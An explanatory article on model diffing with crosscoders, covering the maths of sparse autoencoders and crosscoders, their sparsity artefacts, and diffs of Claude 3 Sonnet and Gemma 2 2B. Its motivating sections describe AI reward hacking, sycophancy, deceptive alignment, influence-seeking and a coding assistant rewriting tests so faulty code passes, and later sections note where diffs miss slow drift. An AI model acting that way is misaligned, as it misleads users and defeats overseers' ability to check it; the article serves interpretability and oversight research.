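# Model diffing with crosscoders: tracking changes in learned dispositions across model versions

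## What is model diffing, and what changes is it meant to catch?

Model diffing is the comparison of two AI models, usually an earlier and a later version of the same one, to find what changed. The term comes from software engineering, where a tool called a diff lists the lines that differ between two versions of a program. A reviewer who already trusts the old version can read that list instead of the whole program. AI safety researchers would like to review language models in the same way. But a language model consists of billions of numerical weights, and further training slightly alters a great many of them, so a list of altered weights would be useless to a reviewer. Most work on model diffing therefore translates what the two models compute internally when they read the same text into units a person can recognise, then compares those.

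Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. They then fine-tune it, using shorter training to shape its behaviour, for instance through examples of good replies or ratings from people. Asked "How do I make cheese?", a base model may continue with more questions, as a web forum would, while a fine-tuned model gives a recipe. Many of the behaviours that worry safety researchers arise during fine-tuning. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) name reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and deceptive alignment (behaving well in training while pursuing some other goal). Their opening example is an OpenAI update that flattered its users to an absurd degree. They add that base models probably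 show such behaviours too, and that fine-tuning likely changes how often they appear and what triggers them.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that standard evaluations cover only the capabilities and tendencies their designers thought to test, so they can miss unexpected changes between two versions of a model. Model diffing compares the two versions to find what differs, without a list of expected changes drawn up beforehand.

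### From a team agenda to a working method

The idea of model diffing is older than the tools for it. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) write that, to their knowledge, OpenAI's Clarity team first stated the problem in 2018. The team studied the inner workings of neural networks, and its leader, Chris Olah, presented model diffing as an important safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019. Later that year Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, published *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a post written after long exchanges with Olah but labelled as Hubinger's own interpretation. Hubinger described model diffing as a systematic way of comparing models in terms of "high-level concepts and abstractions", and suggested that an overseer could use it to follow how a model changes during training.

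Hubinger's post also explains that Olah hoped to catch dangerous proxies for the intended goal before a model was released. Developers would inspect what the model had learned, and if they found such a proxy, they would discard the model and try again. The Clarity team practised with an "auditing game" in which one researcher secretly altered a network, perhaps so that it classified pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles, and another had to identify the alteration from the internals alone. Hubinger added the condition that the model must not be actively trying to deceive the inspection tools.

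Most earlier methods of comparing networks produced a single score for overall similarity, which doesn't show which concepts have appeared or disappeared. In October 2024, Lindsey, Olah and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, a small auxiliary network that describes the internals of two models with one shared list of concepts. They used it to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model and presented the result as preliminary, comparable to a talk at a lab meeting. Later that year, Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, proposed a second method, which trains one such auxiliary network on the base model and then continues training it on the fine-tuned one. LessWrong's page on *Model Diffing* credits the 2019 post with the phrase and the Anthropic team with popularizing it. The page also notes a narrower usage that covers only changes from fine-tuning.

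### The units of comparison

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that many diffing studies use, each list has 2,304 numbers. The list for "bank" in a sentence about loans differs from the list for "bank" in a sentence about a river, because the layers have mixed in information from the surrounding words. Each layer adds its result to the list from the layer below. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and most diffing methods take their measurements there.

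Fine-tuning can change different things in different layers. Dumas and colleagues replaced the layers of the base version of Gemma 2 2B one after another with those of the chat version, which Google fine-tuned for conversation. They then asked the hybrid who had trained it. With only the early layers replaced, it answered that it was ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. It named Gemma and Google only once the replacement had passed layers 20 to 25. They guess that the early chat layers encode "I am a chatbot", and that the remaining base layers turn this into the identity of the most famous chatbot in the pretraining text.

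A neuron, which is a single number in a model's activations, sometimes responds to the word "blue" and little else, but more often it responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that cuts across many neurons. For example, two neurons can store three concepts if the three directions lie 120 degrees apart on a plane. When one concept is present at strength 1, a reading along either of the other two directions gives −0.5, and treating negative readings as zero removes this interference. The scheme fails when several concepts occur together, so it suits rare concepts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models and that some concepts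 do not correspond to straight directions.

A feature is one of these learned directions, together with the kind of input that activates it. Dumas and colleagues found one in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B whose activation reached about 48 on the sentence "The Eiffel tower is in Texas" and stayed at zero when the sentence said Paris instead. It appears to respond to false statements by the user.

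To find features without knowing them in advance, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a small network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation list h into a much longer list z of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the original from the few that remain:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each d is a decoder vector, the direction that one feature adds to the rebuilt activations. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the z values, and the penalty keeps most features inactive. For the word "Texas" above, an SAE might replace 2,304 unreadable numbers with a hundred active features, perhaps including one for American states and one for errors of fact. After training, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a description,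 which becomes its label.

A label drawn from such passages is still a guess about what the feature does, and researchers usually test it by steering. They add a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model runs and check whether the output changes as expected from the label. When Dumas and colleagues did this with features for harmful requests and for stereotypes, the model refused to explain how to make cheese, citing safety in one case and harmful stereotypes in the other. Barez and colleagues treat a successful steering test as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation, since the added direction may also disturb other computations. They also point out that finding a feature, such as one for confessing past faults, in a fine-tuned model but not in its base model doesn't establish that the fine-tuned model uses the feature or that the base model has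 no other way to produce the same behavior.

### How much does fine-tuning change?

Reading a diff saves work only if the diff is short. Dumas and colleagues argue that it should be, because fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than pretraining and aims at narrower changes. The most direct evidence comes from applying an SAE trained on a base model to the fine-tuned version. If fine-tuning reorganized the model's concepts, that SAE should reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations badly. Connor Kissane and colleagues tested this in *SAEs usually transfer* (2024) by replacing a chat model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measuring how much the model's word prediction suffered. For Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base model's SAE did about as well as one trained on the chat model.

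Google DeepMind's researchers repeated the exercise for *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs, on 1,024 conversations generated by the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Here too, the base model's SAEs damaged word prediction almost as little as SAEs made for the tuned model. The researchers speculate that fine-tuning mostly strengthens or weakens existing features and adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next word. The result is therefore limited reassurance, because a tendency that appears in one conversation in a thousand would barely change the average prediction error, even if it mattered for safety.

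Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) failed to transfer between the base and chat models of the first version of Gemma 2B, where Kissane and colleagues found an unusually large difference in weights between the two. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, Taras Kutsyk and colleagues conclude that whether SAEs transfer depends on the model and on how its developers fine-tuned it.

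Other evidence supports this too. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder et al., 2025) cites studies in which fine-tuning mainly altered the upper layers, left the weights close to their starting values, and needed only a few independent adjustments to reach its result. In the Claude 3 Sonnet comparison, Lindsey and colleagues counted between four and five thousand features specific to each model out of a million, and almost all the shared features pointed in closely matching directions in both models. That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the model-specific features had no immediately clear meaning, and later work found that crosscoders of this design make errors in classifying features as shared or model-specific. A few thousand shared features also matched poorly or pointed in opposing directions, and the team suspected these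 were old concepts put to new use.

Reasoning models, which developers fine-tune to work through problems at length before answering, are a clear example of such reuse. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, the habit of abandoning a line of thought and starting again. They found a direction in the base model Llama-3.1-8B that causes backtracking when added to the activations of a reasoning model derived from it, but not when added to those of the base model itself. The direction existed before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning connected it to the behaviour.

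*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) extends this idea into the hypothesis that reasoning models may learn when to use mechanisms the base model already has. It adds that a rule for coordinating several mechanisms over a long answer is hard to break down into individual features. If so, a small change in the list of features could have large effects. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) reports something close to that. It models step-by-step reasoning in models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters as movement between a few hidden states, and concludes that fine-tuning reorganises this movement globally. Transplanting the reasoning model's dynamics into base models improved their performance on hard problems. The SAE results concern which concepts a model has, while this study concerns the order in which a model moves through its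 states, so both can be right.

It is therefore fair to assume that fine-tuning changes few of the features in an ordinary chat model, but doubtful that it changes little about how the model uses them. The first assumption may also become less accurate as developers put more resources into fine-tuning. Lindsey and colleagues expected crosscoders to be most useful, relative to reusing a base model's SAE, when fine-tuning takes a larger share of the training computation.

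### Proxy-seeking, influence-seeking and drift

The changes that matter most for safety are changes in disposition, meaning a stable tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. A single flattering reply doesn't establish a disposition, but a model has one if it sides with its users' mistakes in history questions, medical questions and code review alike. Two dispositions get particular attention in the safety literature because of *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The essay describes two scenarios that are less dramatic than a malicious machine suddenly seizing control.

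In Christiano's story about measurement, machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure quickly, but only a little better at reaching other goals. Trial and error will find ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it will not show whether he should, because no short-term measure of that exists. Likewise, machine learning will help more with reducing reported crime than with preventing crime. For a time, people notice when a measure no longer tracks what it stood for and fix it, but eventually the fixes become too complex for unaided human judgement. Christiano expects no single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Following this story, a model is proxy-seeking when it pursues a measurable stand-in, such as approval or a test score, instead of the result the stand-in represents. For example, a coding assistant might rewrite the tests so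 that its faulty program passes.

Christiano's other story concerns influence-seeking, which for a model means acting to gain or keep power or resources beyond what the task needs. Training searches through many policies, or ways of acting, and keeps those that score well. Some policies might seek influence for its own sake, and these would also score well, because pleasing the people who set the scores is a good way to gain influence. The score alone then cannot separate a policy that shares its developers' goals from one that only acts as if it does. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking. A great many different goals would lead to it, which is worrying. But training modifies successful policies gradually, and may settle on roughly the right behaviour before influence-seeking is sophisticated enough to raise the score. Even so, he argues, if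 a capable model's grasp of its goal is still imperfect, a change that makes it slightly more influence-seeking could improve its score as much as one that improves its grasp of the goal. Influence-seeking systems would look useful and harmless for a long time, and would act against their operators only when recovery had become impossible.

Drift is a change in disposition that builds up in small steps over many versions. The idea extends Christiano's account of a society that gradually loses control, and of training that accumulates small modifications, to successive releases of one model, which he does not discuss. Planted and sudden changes are easier to study. To plant a change, experimenters deliberately train an unwanted trait into a model in one round, often with narrow data, so they know what a diff should show. A sudden change, such as one caused by a single bad update, has its effect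 concentrated between two neighbouring versions.

Drift can go unnoticed when each model version is compared only with the one before it. Suppose a model endorses users' mistakes 10 per cent of the time, and the rate rises by one percentage point with each release. A test of 300 questions has a sampling error of nearly two points, so it can't reliably detect any single step, yet after ten releases the rate has doubled. A reviewer can keep an old version as a fixed reference, but the longer comparison also includes every legitimate change made in the meantime. It is also technically harder. Barez and colleagues note that an SAE trained at one point in training works less well at another, because the directions of the features move. Researchers call this movement feature drift, and it can occur without any change in what the model tends to do.

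If later training mostly re-weights existing features, as the evidence on fine-tuning suggests, a model that slowly comes to value approval would probably use its old features for praise or agreement a little more often or more strongly with each release, without gaining a new "seek approval" feature. A diff that reported only features exclusive to one version would miss this change. Barez and colleagues define model diffing broadly enough to include differences in how two models use the features they share, which is most likely where slow change would appear.

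The safety case for model diffing depends on two claims. The first is that comparing the internals of two model versions finds real changes in disposition, rather than artefacts of the method or new features that don't affect behaviour. The second is that the comparison would still find such changes if they emerged slowly over many versions, mixed with the changes the developers intended. Published experiments mainly address the first claim, and the second is so far an inference from them.

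## How does a crosscoder compare two models?

Comparing two models feature by feature requires matching their features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the base model and another trained on the fine-tuned model produce separate lists of features with no shared numbering. Feature 812 in one may correspond to feature 9,040 in the other, to three features, or to none. SAE training also starts from random values, so two runs can divide the same concepts differently even on one model. Lindsey and colleagues faced this problem when comparing the layers of a single model. They thought it would be difficult to match separately trained features afterwards, partly because of this randomness. Their crosscoder does the matching during training by learning one list of features for everything it compares.

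Within a single model, a concept often persists through many layers while its direction shifts, so a crosscoder gives each feature a separate direction for every layer. Two directions belong to the same feature if they are active on the same pieces of text, even when they point different ways. For model diffing, the crosscoder gives each feature a separate direction for each model instead of each layer, and the method extends to more than two models.

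### From text to features and back

A comparison starts with pairs of activations. Researchers run the same passage through the base model and the fine-tuned model, choose a layer, usually the middle one, and record the activations of every token in both. For Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, each token gives two lists of 2,304 numbers. Call the base model's list hᵇ and the fine-tuned model's list hᵗ. The encoder converts the pair into one set of feature strengths, with a single number zⱼ for each feature j:

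zⱼ = ReLU(eⱼᵇ · hᵇ + eⱼᵗ · hᵗ + cⱼ)

Here eⱼᵇ and eⱼᵗ are the feature's two encoder vectors, one list of weights for each model. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, so each term measures how well one model's activations fit the pattern the feature detects. The constant cⱼ raises or lowers the threshold for the feature to activate, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero.

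The decoder then rebuilds each model's activations from the same strengths, using a different set of directions for each model:

ĥᵇ = z₁d₁ᵇ + z₂d₂ᵇ + … + zₙdₙᵇ + aᵇ

ĥᵗ = z₁d₁ᵗ + z₂d₂ᵗ + … + zₙdₙᵗ + aᵗ

The hats mark rebuilt activations. Feature j has two decoder vectors, dⱼᵇ for the base model and dⱼᵗ for the fine-tuned one. The constants aᵇ and aᵗ are the parts of the activations that don't depend on the text. Both lines use the same feature strengths, so any difference in how the two models represent a feature has to appear in its decoder vectors.

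Training adjusts all of these weights to reduce a loss, averaged over many millions of tokens:

L = ‖hᵇ − ĥᵇ‖² + ‖hᵗ − ĥᵗ‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ (‖dⱼᵇ‖ + ‖dⱼᵗ‖)

The double bars denote the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The first two terms are the reconstruction errors for the two models. The last term is the sparsity penalty, which multiplies each active feature's strength by the combined length of its decoder vectors and adds up the results. Researchers choose the number λ, which sets how much reconstruction quality they will give up for fewer active features. The penalty includes the lengths because the crosscoder could otherwise halve every strength, double every decoder vector and rebuild the same activations with half the penalty.

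*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* describes a crosscoder in which each feature's decoder vectors for the two models start out identical. Every feature therefore begins as shared, and becomes exclusive to one model only if training shrinks its decoder vector for the other.

### A worked example

Suppose that activations have only two entries. On some token, the base model's activations are (3, 0) and the fine-tuned model's are (3, 2). A crosscoder can describe this pair with two features. The shared feature has decoder vector (1, 0) in both models and activates at strength 3. The exclusive feature has decoder vector (0, 1) in the fine-tuned model and (0, 0) in the base model, and activates at strength 2. The rebuilt activations are then

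base: 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 0) = (3, 0)

fine-tuned: 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 2)

Both reconstructions are exact, so the loss consists only of the sparsity penalty. The shared feature's two decoder vectors each have length 1, so it contributes 3 × 2 = 6. The exclusive feature's decoder vector has length 1 in one model and 0 in the other, so it contributes 2 × 1 = 2. The sparsity penalty is therefore 8λ.

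For this token alone, a single feature with decoder vectors (1, 0) and (1, ⅔), active at strength 3, also rebuilds both lists exactly, with a lower sparsity penalty of about 6.6. But if both models have activations of (3, 0) on the next token, this combined feature still adds 2 to the fine-tuned model's second entry, whereas the separate shared feature rebuilds both lists exactly. A crosscoder has a limited number of features and can't keep one for every combination, so concepts that vary independently tend to get their own features. This is also why training needs a large and varied body of text.

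Suppose that on a third token the fine-tuned model's activations are (3, 0) but the base model's are (0, 0), because fine-tuning has taught the model to apply an old concept in a new situation. The shared feature can't describe this, since activating it at strength 3 would put a 3 in both models' activations. The crosscoder needs a second feature with the same direction in the fine-tuned model and a base decoder vector of zero. That feature looks like a new concept exclusive to the fine-tuned model, although the base model has the concept and only fails to use it on this kind of text. Minder and colleagues list as a significant limitation that the architecture can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that now activates in different places.

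### Why the penalty adds the two lengths separately

A crosscoder encodes and reconstructs activations the same way as an ordinary SAE trained on hᵇ and hᵗ joined into one list of 4,608 numbers, but its penalty differs. The SAE multiplies zⱼ by the length of the two decoder vectors joined together, √(‖dⱼᵇ‖² + ‖dⱼᵗ‖²), while the crosscoder multiplies zⱼ by the sum of their separate lengths, ‖dⱼᵇ‖ + ‖dⱼᵗ‖.

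In the worked example, the single combined length would reduce the shared feature's penalty from 6 to 3 × √2, about 4.2, and leave the exclusive feature's penalty at 2. The combined length therefore penalizes any feature that serves both models less than the plain sum does. Under the plain sum, each model adds the same penalty for a feature as it would on its own.

The more important difference arises when one decoder vector is close to zero. Take a feature that the fine-tuned model uses heavily, hold its strength z fixed, and suppose that the base model's activations contain its direction in a small amount m. If the base decoder vector has length ℓ, it rebuilds zℓ of that amount, and the part of the loss that depends on ℓ is

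(m − zℓ)² + λzℓ

This is smallest when zℓ = m − λ/2, and if m is below λ/2 the best length is zero. With λ = 1, m = 0.4 in the base model gives a base decoder vector of length zero, while m = 2 gives a rebuilt amount of 1.5. Under the combined length, the penalty hardly changes as ℓ rises from zero, because the fine-tuned model's longer vector makes up most of the total under the square root. If that vector has length 1, adding a base vector of length 0.1 raises the combined length by only 0.005, whereas it raises the plain sum by 0.1. Even a slight trace in the base model would then lead to a small base vector, and no feature would be cleanly exclusive to one model.

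Consistent with the algebra, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that taking the length over both models at once does not produce features exclusive to one model. Lindsey and colleagues found the combined length more efficient at rebuilding activations from few active features, and suggest using it when exclusive features don't matter.

Some later work uses the name crosscoder for a design without this property. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes one that joins the activations of a small model, SmolLM2-360M, and its fine-tuned version, then penalises only the sum of the feature strengths. Because the penalty leaves out the decoder lengths, the loss doesn't push features towards one model, so the paper's results are weak evidence about the design Lindsey and colleagues proposed.

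The plain sum can produce false differences in two ways. It erases weak traces that are really there, as the threshold of λ/2 shows, and it gives one shared feature the same penalty as a pair of exclusive features with the same directions. In the worked example, the pair's penalty would be 3 + 3 = 6, the same as the shared feature's. Many newer crosscoders therefore drop the penalty and use BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK uses the sum of the two lengths too, ranking features by zⱼ(‖dⱼᵇ‖ + ‖dⱼᵗ‖).

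### Scoring a feature

After training, researchers sort the features by comparing the lengths of their decoder vectors. The relative decoder norm, a score from 0 to 1, has two versions in the literature. The simpler one is the fine-tuned model's share of the summed lengths:

R = ‖dⱼᵗ‖ / (‖dⱼᵇ‖ + ‖dⱼᵗ‖)

Minder and Dumas's version divides the difference between the lengths by the larger of the two:

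Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖dⱼᵗ‖ − ‖dⱼᵇ‖) / max(‖dⱼᵇ‖, ‖dⱼᵗ‖))

Both versions give 1 for a feature that helps rebuild only the fine-tuned model's activations, 0 for one that helps rebuild only the base model's, and 0.5 when the feature's two vectors have equal length. They differ between these values. If the fine-tuned vector has length 2.0 and the base vector 0.1, the share is 2.0/2.1, or about 0.95, while the other version gives ½ × (1 + 1.9/2.0) = 0.975.

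| Length in fine-tuned model | Length in base model | Share of summed lengths | Larger length as divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The difference between the two versions matters when comparing papers' cut-offs. Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-only if it scores 0.9 or higher, which on their version allows a base vector up to a fifth as long as the chat vector. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.95 on the share version, which allows the shorter vector to be only about a nineteenth as long as the other. A feature with vectors of length 2.0 and 0.4 would be exclusive by the first cut-off but not by the second. The share version is more common. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) also uses it, but with the base model's length in the numerator, so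 a score near 1 marks a base-only feature.

Researchers assign the score after training, and the features it labels exclusive rarely have a decoder vector of exactly zero for the other model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, say that this practically never happens in standard crosscoders. They used a BatchTopK crosscoder to compare two unrelated chat models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Even the 500 features most biased towards each model contributed something to the other. The Llama group had an average share of 0.89, which corresponds to a Qwen vector about an eighth as long as the Llama one. In the Qwen group, the Llama vector was about a fifth as long as the Qwen one.

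The middle of the scale can shift too. Gemma's chat model has larger activations than its base model, so the chat model's decoder vectors tend to be longer. Minder and colleagues found that this moved the cluster of shared features above 0.5. A score slightly over 0.5 may therefore reflect the general scale of the chat model's activations rather than anything specific to the feature.

Comparing the decoder vectors' lengths also misses differences in direction. A feature whose decoder vector is (1, 0) in the base model and (0, 1) in the fine-tuned model scores 0.5 on both versions, even though the vectors are perpendicular. Researchers therefore also compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. A shared feature with a low cosine similarity activates on the same text in both models but affects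 their activations differently.

Decoder vectors also don't show what makes a feature activate. *fmxcoders* (2026) examined crosscoders that span the layers of a single model and found that only one or two layers on average effectively drove each feature's activation, even though decoder lengths were spread evenly over the layers. Similarly, in a crosscoder that compares two models, a feature with equal decoder lengths might depend almost entirely on the fine-tuned model's activations, and the relative decoder norm would still class it as shared. The experiment compared layers rather than models, so looking at the encoder vectors would be a way to check whether this happens.

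### The first diff: Claude 3 Sonnet

In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features' relative decoder norms clustered near 0, 0.5 and 1, with few in between. Each model had four to five thousand exclusive features, which together made up about one per cent of the total.

Some exclusive features made sense as products of fine-tuning. Several features exclusive to the base model represented human-assistant conversations that conflict with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave, including dialogues with a smartphone assistant. But the researchers said they had picked these examples by hand, and most exclusive features were hard to interpret. When they instead started from particular tokens of interest and looked at which features activated there, they often found clear ones, so they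 considered the results mixed.

Most shared features had closely aligned decoder vectors, but a few thousand did not. The team suspected that these were old concepts used in new ways, but did not investigate this in depth. In later diffs of smaller models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that such features often activate on a single token in specific contexts. This makes them easier to interpret than many exclusive features, but doesn't show how the change in direction affects the model's behaviour.

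Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also offered an explanation for the unreadable exclusive features, which activated about ten times as often as shared ones and on seemingly unrelated text. A shared feature incurs the penalty for two decoder vectors, but it also reduces the error in two models. Suppose a feature reduces the error by 5 in each model that uses it, at a penalty of 2 per model. It improves the loss by 6 if it is shared, but by only 3 if it is exclusive. When features are scarce, training therefore favours shared ones. An exclusive feature is learned only if it covers more text, which can mean representing several unrelated concepts at once.

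They tested this on artificial activations with known true features. With 450 true features and a crosscoder that had 4,096, exclusive and shared features activated about equally often. With 700 true features and a crosscoder that had 1,024, the exclusive ones activated more often. Real models presumably contain far more concepts than any crosscoder has features, so the second case is the realistic one. As a partial remedy, they forced about 10,000 of some 250,000 features to be shared and reduced the penalty on them to between a tenth and a fifth of its usual value. These features absorbed much of what the models had in common. In a diff of a smaller Claude model, most of the remaining exclusive features then had a single recognisable meaning, mostly related to tool use and chatbot behaviour.

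The nearly equal numbers of exclusive features in the two models are harder to explain. If fine-tuning mainly added concepts, the fine-tuned model should have more. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw the same symmetry in their own diffs. Removing chat transcripts from the training text cut the number of exclusive features by about 20 per cent, but the numbers in the two models stayed nearly equal. In their artificial data, the symmetry appeared only when they simulated concepts that were present in both models but active at different times, as with the third token in the worked example. If the same thing happens in real models, many of the thousands of exclusive features would be pairs, one for each model, that reflect a change in when an old concept is active. The researchers consider this a plausible explanation for at least part of the symmetry.

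### The open replication on Gemma 2 2B

Anthropic did not release its crosscoder, and outsiders could not have checked it without access to Claude's internals. Within days, Connor Kissane and colleagues published *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024), a replication on a public model, with the weights and code. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from chatbot conversations.

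Kissane and colleagues again found three clusters, and most shared features again had closely aligned directions, with a few exceptions at low or negative cosine similarity. This time the clusters were not symmetric, with about 225 features specific to the chat model and about 60 specific to the base model. They couldn't say whether the asymmetry came from Gemma itself or from their training set-up. Their code, *crosscoder model diff replication*, computes the score as the chat model's share of the summed lengths.

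They examined only a handful of interesting features. One chat-specific feature appeared to activate at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant's reply, and one base-specific feature at the point where an assistant begins to answer. They suggested that fine-tuning may have to delete and replace the base model's older representation of such exchanges. Shared features were easier to interpret but less informative about fine-tuning. One shared feature activated at the end of acronyms in parentheses and made a closing parenthesis more likely in both models.

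Both models must read the same text, but chat models expect special markers around each turn of a conversation. Gemma's official format often broke the base model, which had not been trained on it, so Kissane and colleagues replaced the markers with the plain labels "User" and "Assistant". This may have hidden some of the difference between the models, because when Minder and colleagues kept the official format, 40 per cent of the chat-only features in their BatchTopK crosscoder activated mainly on the markers.

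Minder and colleagues also rescored the public crosscoder with their own version of the relative decoder norm. They counted 265 chat-only features, 98 base-only, 14,652 shared and 1,369 that fell between the categories. They trained their own crosscoder with the same kind of penalty on the same layer of the same two models, but with 73,728 features and the official format. It had 3,176 chat-only features, or 4.3 per cent of its dictionary, compared with 1.6 per cent for the public one. The number of exclusive features therefore depends heavily on the crosscoder's size and training, so a reviewer can't use it to measure how much fine-tuning changed a model.

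Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder used an average of 81 active features per token and explained about 78 per cent of the variation in both models' activations. When they replaced the original activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions, the models kept about 95 per cent of the word-prediction quality that is lost when the activations are set to zero. The researchers judged this good enough for research, with substantial room for improvement. The crosscoder does not capture the remaining 22 per cent of the variation, so a change confined to that part would not appear in any feature, shared or exclusive.

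## Why do crosscoders report false differences and miss real ones?

Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B with the original sparsity penalty, and 3,176 of its features scored as exclusive to the chat model. Dumas and colleagues write that most of these looked like noise rather than meaningful concepts. A base decoder vector of length zero shows only that the crosscoder doesn't use the feature to rebuild the base model's activations, so the base model may still contain the concept. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* traces the false labels to the penalty, which can remove a base decoder vector through two mechanisms, complete shrinkage and latent decoupling ("latent" is the paper's word for a feature).

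### Complete shrinkage

Complete shrinkage follows from the earlier algebra, in which the penalty erased weak traces. If a model's activations contain a concept in amount s, the crosscoder rebuilds only

b = max(0, s − λ/2)

With λ = 0.3, a concept present in the base model at s = 0.1 therefore gets a decoder length of zero.

Now suppose that the chat model contains the same concept at 0.4, and that the feature activates at strength 1. The crosscoder rebuilds 0.25 of it in the chat model and nothing in the base model, so the relative decoder norm is 1. The true amounts, 0.4 and 0.1, would give a score of 0.875 on Minder and Dumas's version, below their cut-off of 0.9 for a chat-only feature. Fine-tuning has made the concept four times as strong, but the concept appears new in the diff. This kind of mistake is likely, since fine-tuning seems mostly to strengthen and weaken existing features.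 The base model's 0.1 remains in the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the crosscoder fails to rebuild, where researchers can look for it.

### Latent decoupling

Latent decoupling happens because, as in the earlier worked example, the penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two separate copies. At strength 3, with decoder vectors of length 1, the penalty is 6 either way, leaving out the factor λ. The loss therefore doesn't favor the shared feature.

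In real models, the two versions may use the same concept on partly different text. As an invented example, suppose that both models represent apology by the same direction. Both activate it on written apologies, only the chat model activates it on harmful requests, and only the base model activates it on customer-service scripts. An accurate crosscoder would learn three features, one for each situation. A crosscoder with only two features, one for each model, does equally well under the original penalty:

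| Text | Models using the concept | Penalty with three features | Penalty with two features | Active features, three-feature version | Active features, two-feature version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written apologies | both | 6 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmful requests | chat | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Customer-service scripts | base | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The two-feature version leaves room in the dictionary for another concept. But its chat-only feature also activates on written apologies, where the base model uses the concept just as much, so a reviewer might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning taught the model to apologise.

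Minder and colleagues looked for such copies by comparing the chat vectors of the chat-only features with the base vectors of the base-only ones. They found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some pairs often activated strongly on the same text, as decoupling predicts. About 60 per cent activated mainly on different text, and a few almost never activated together, which suggests that both models encode the concept in the same way but use it in different situations. These pairs include only a small fraction of the 3,176 features. But decoupling doesn't require an exact copy, because several base features together can reconstruct what a chat-only feature represents.

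### Latent scaling: testing whether a feature is really exclusive

To find false labels, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling, which checks whether a chat-only feature's direction helps explain the base model's activations. The test ignores the base decoder vector, since that is the part the penalty may have distorted. It takes the feature's strengths zⱼ and its chat decoder vector dⱼᵗ, and finds the single multiplier β that brings their product closest to the base model's activations over many tokens:

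βⱼᵇ = the β that minimises Σᵢ ‖β zⱼ(xᵢ) dⱼᵗ − hᵇ(xᵢ)‖²

Here xᵢ is the i-th piece of text. This is an ordinary least-squares fit with an exact solution. For a decoder vector of length 1, the solution is the sum of zⱼ × (dⱼᵗ · hᵇ) over all tokens, divided by the sum of zⱼ². The same fit to the chat model's activations gives βⱼᵗ, and the test result is the ratio

νⱼ = βⱼᵇ / βⱼᵗ

A ratio near 0 means that the feature's direction is absent from the base model when the feature is active, and a ratio near 1 means that it is present about equally in both models. The ratio has the chat value as its denominator because directions overlap in a crowded activation space, so even a truly new feature may explain a little of the base model's activations by accident.

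In a simplified case, where a feature is either on or off, β equals the concept's strength in the activations multiplied by the probability that the concept is present when the feature is active. If a feature is active on 100 tokens and the chat model has the concept at full strength on all of them, the ratio of the base model's β to the chat model's is 0.3 whether the base model has the concept at full strength on 30 of those tokens or at 30 per cent strength on all 100. Latent scaling therefore shows that the base model has some of the concept, but not whether fine-tuning made the concept stronger or more frequent.

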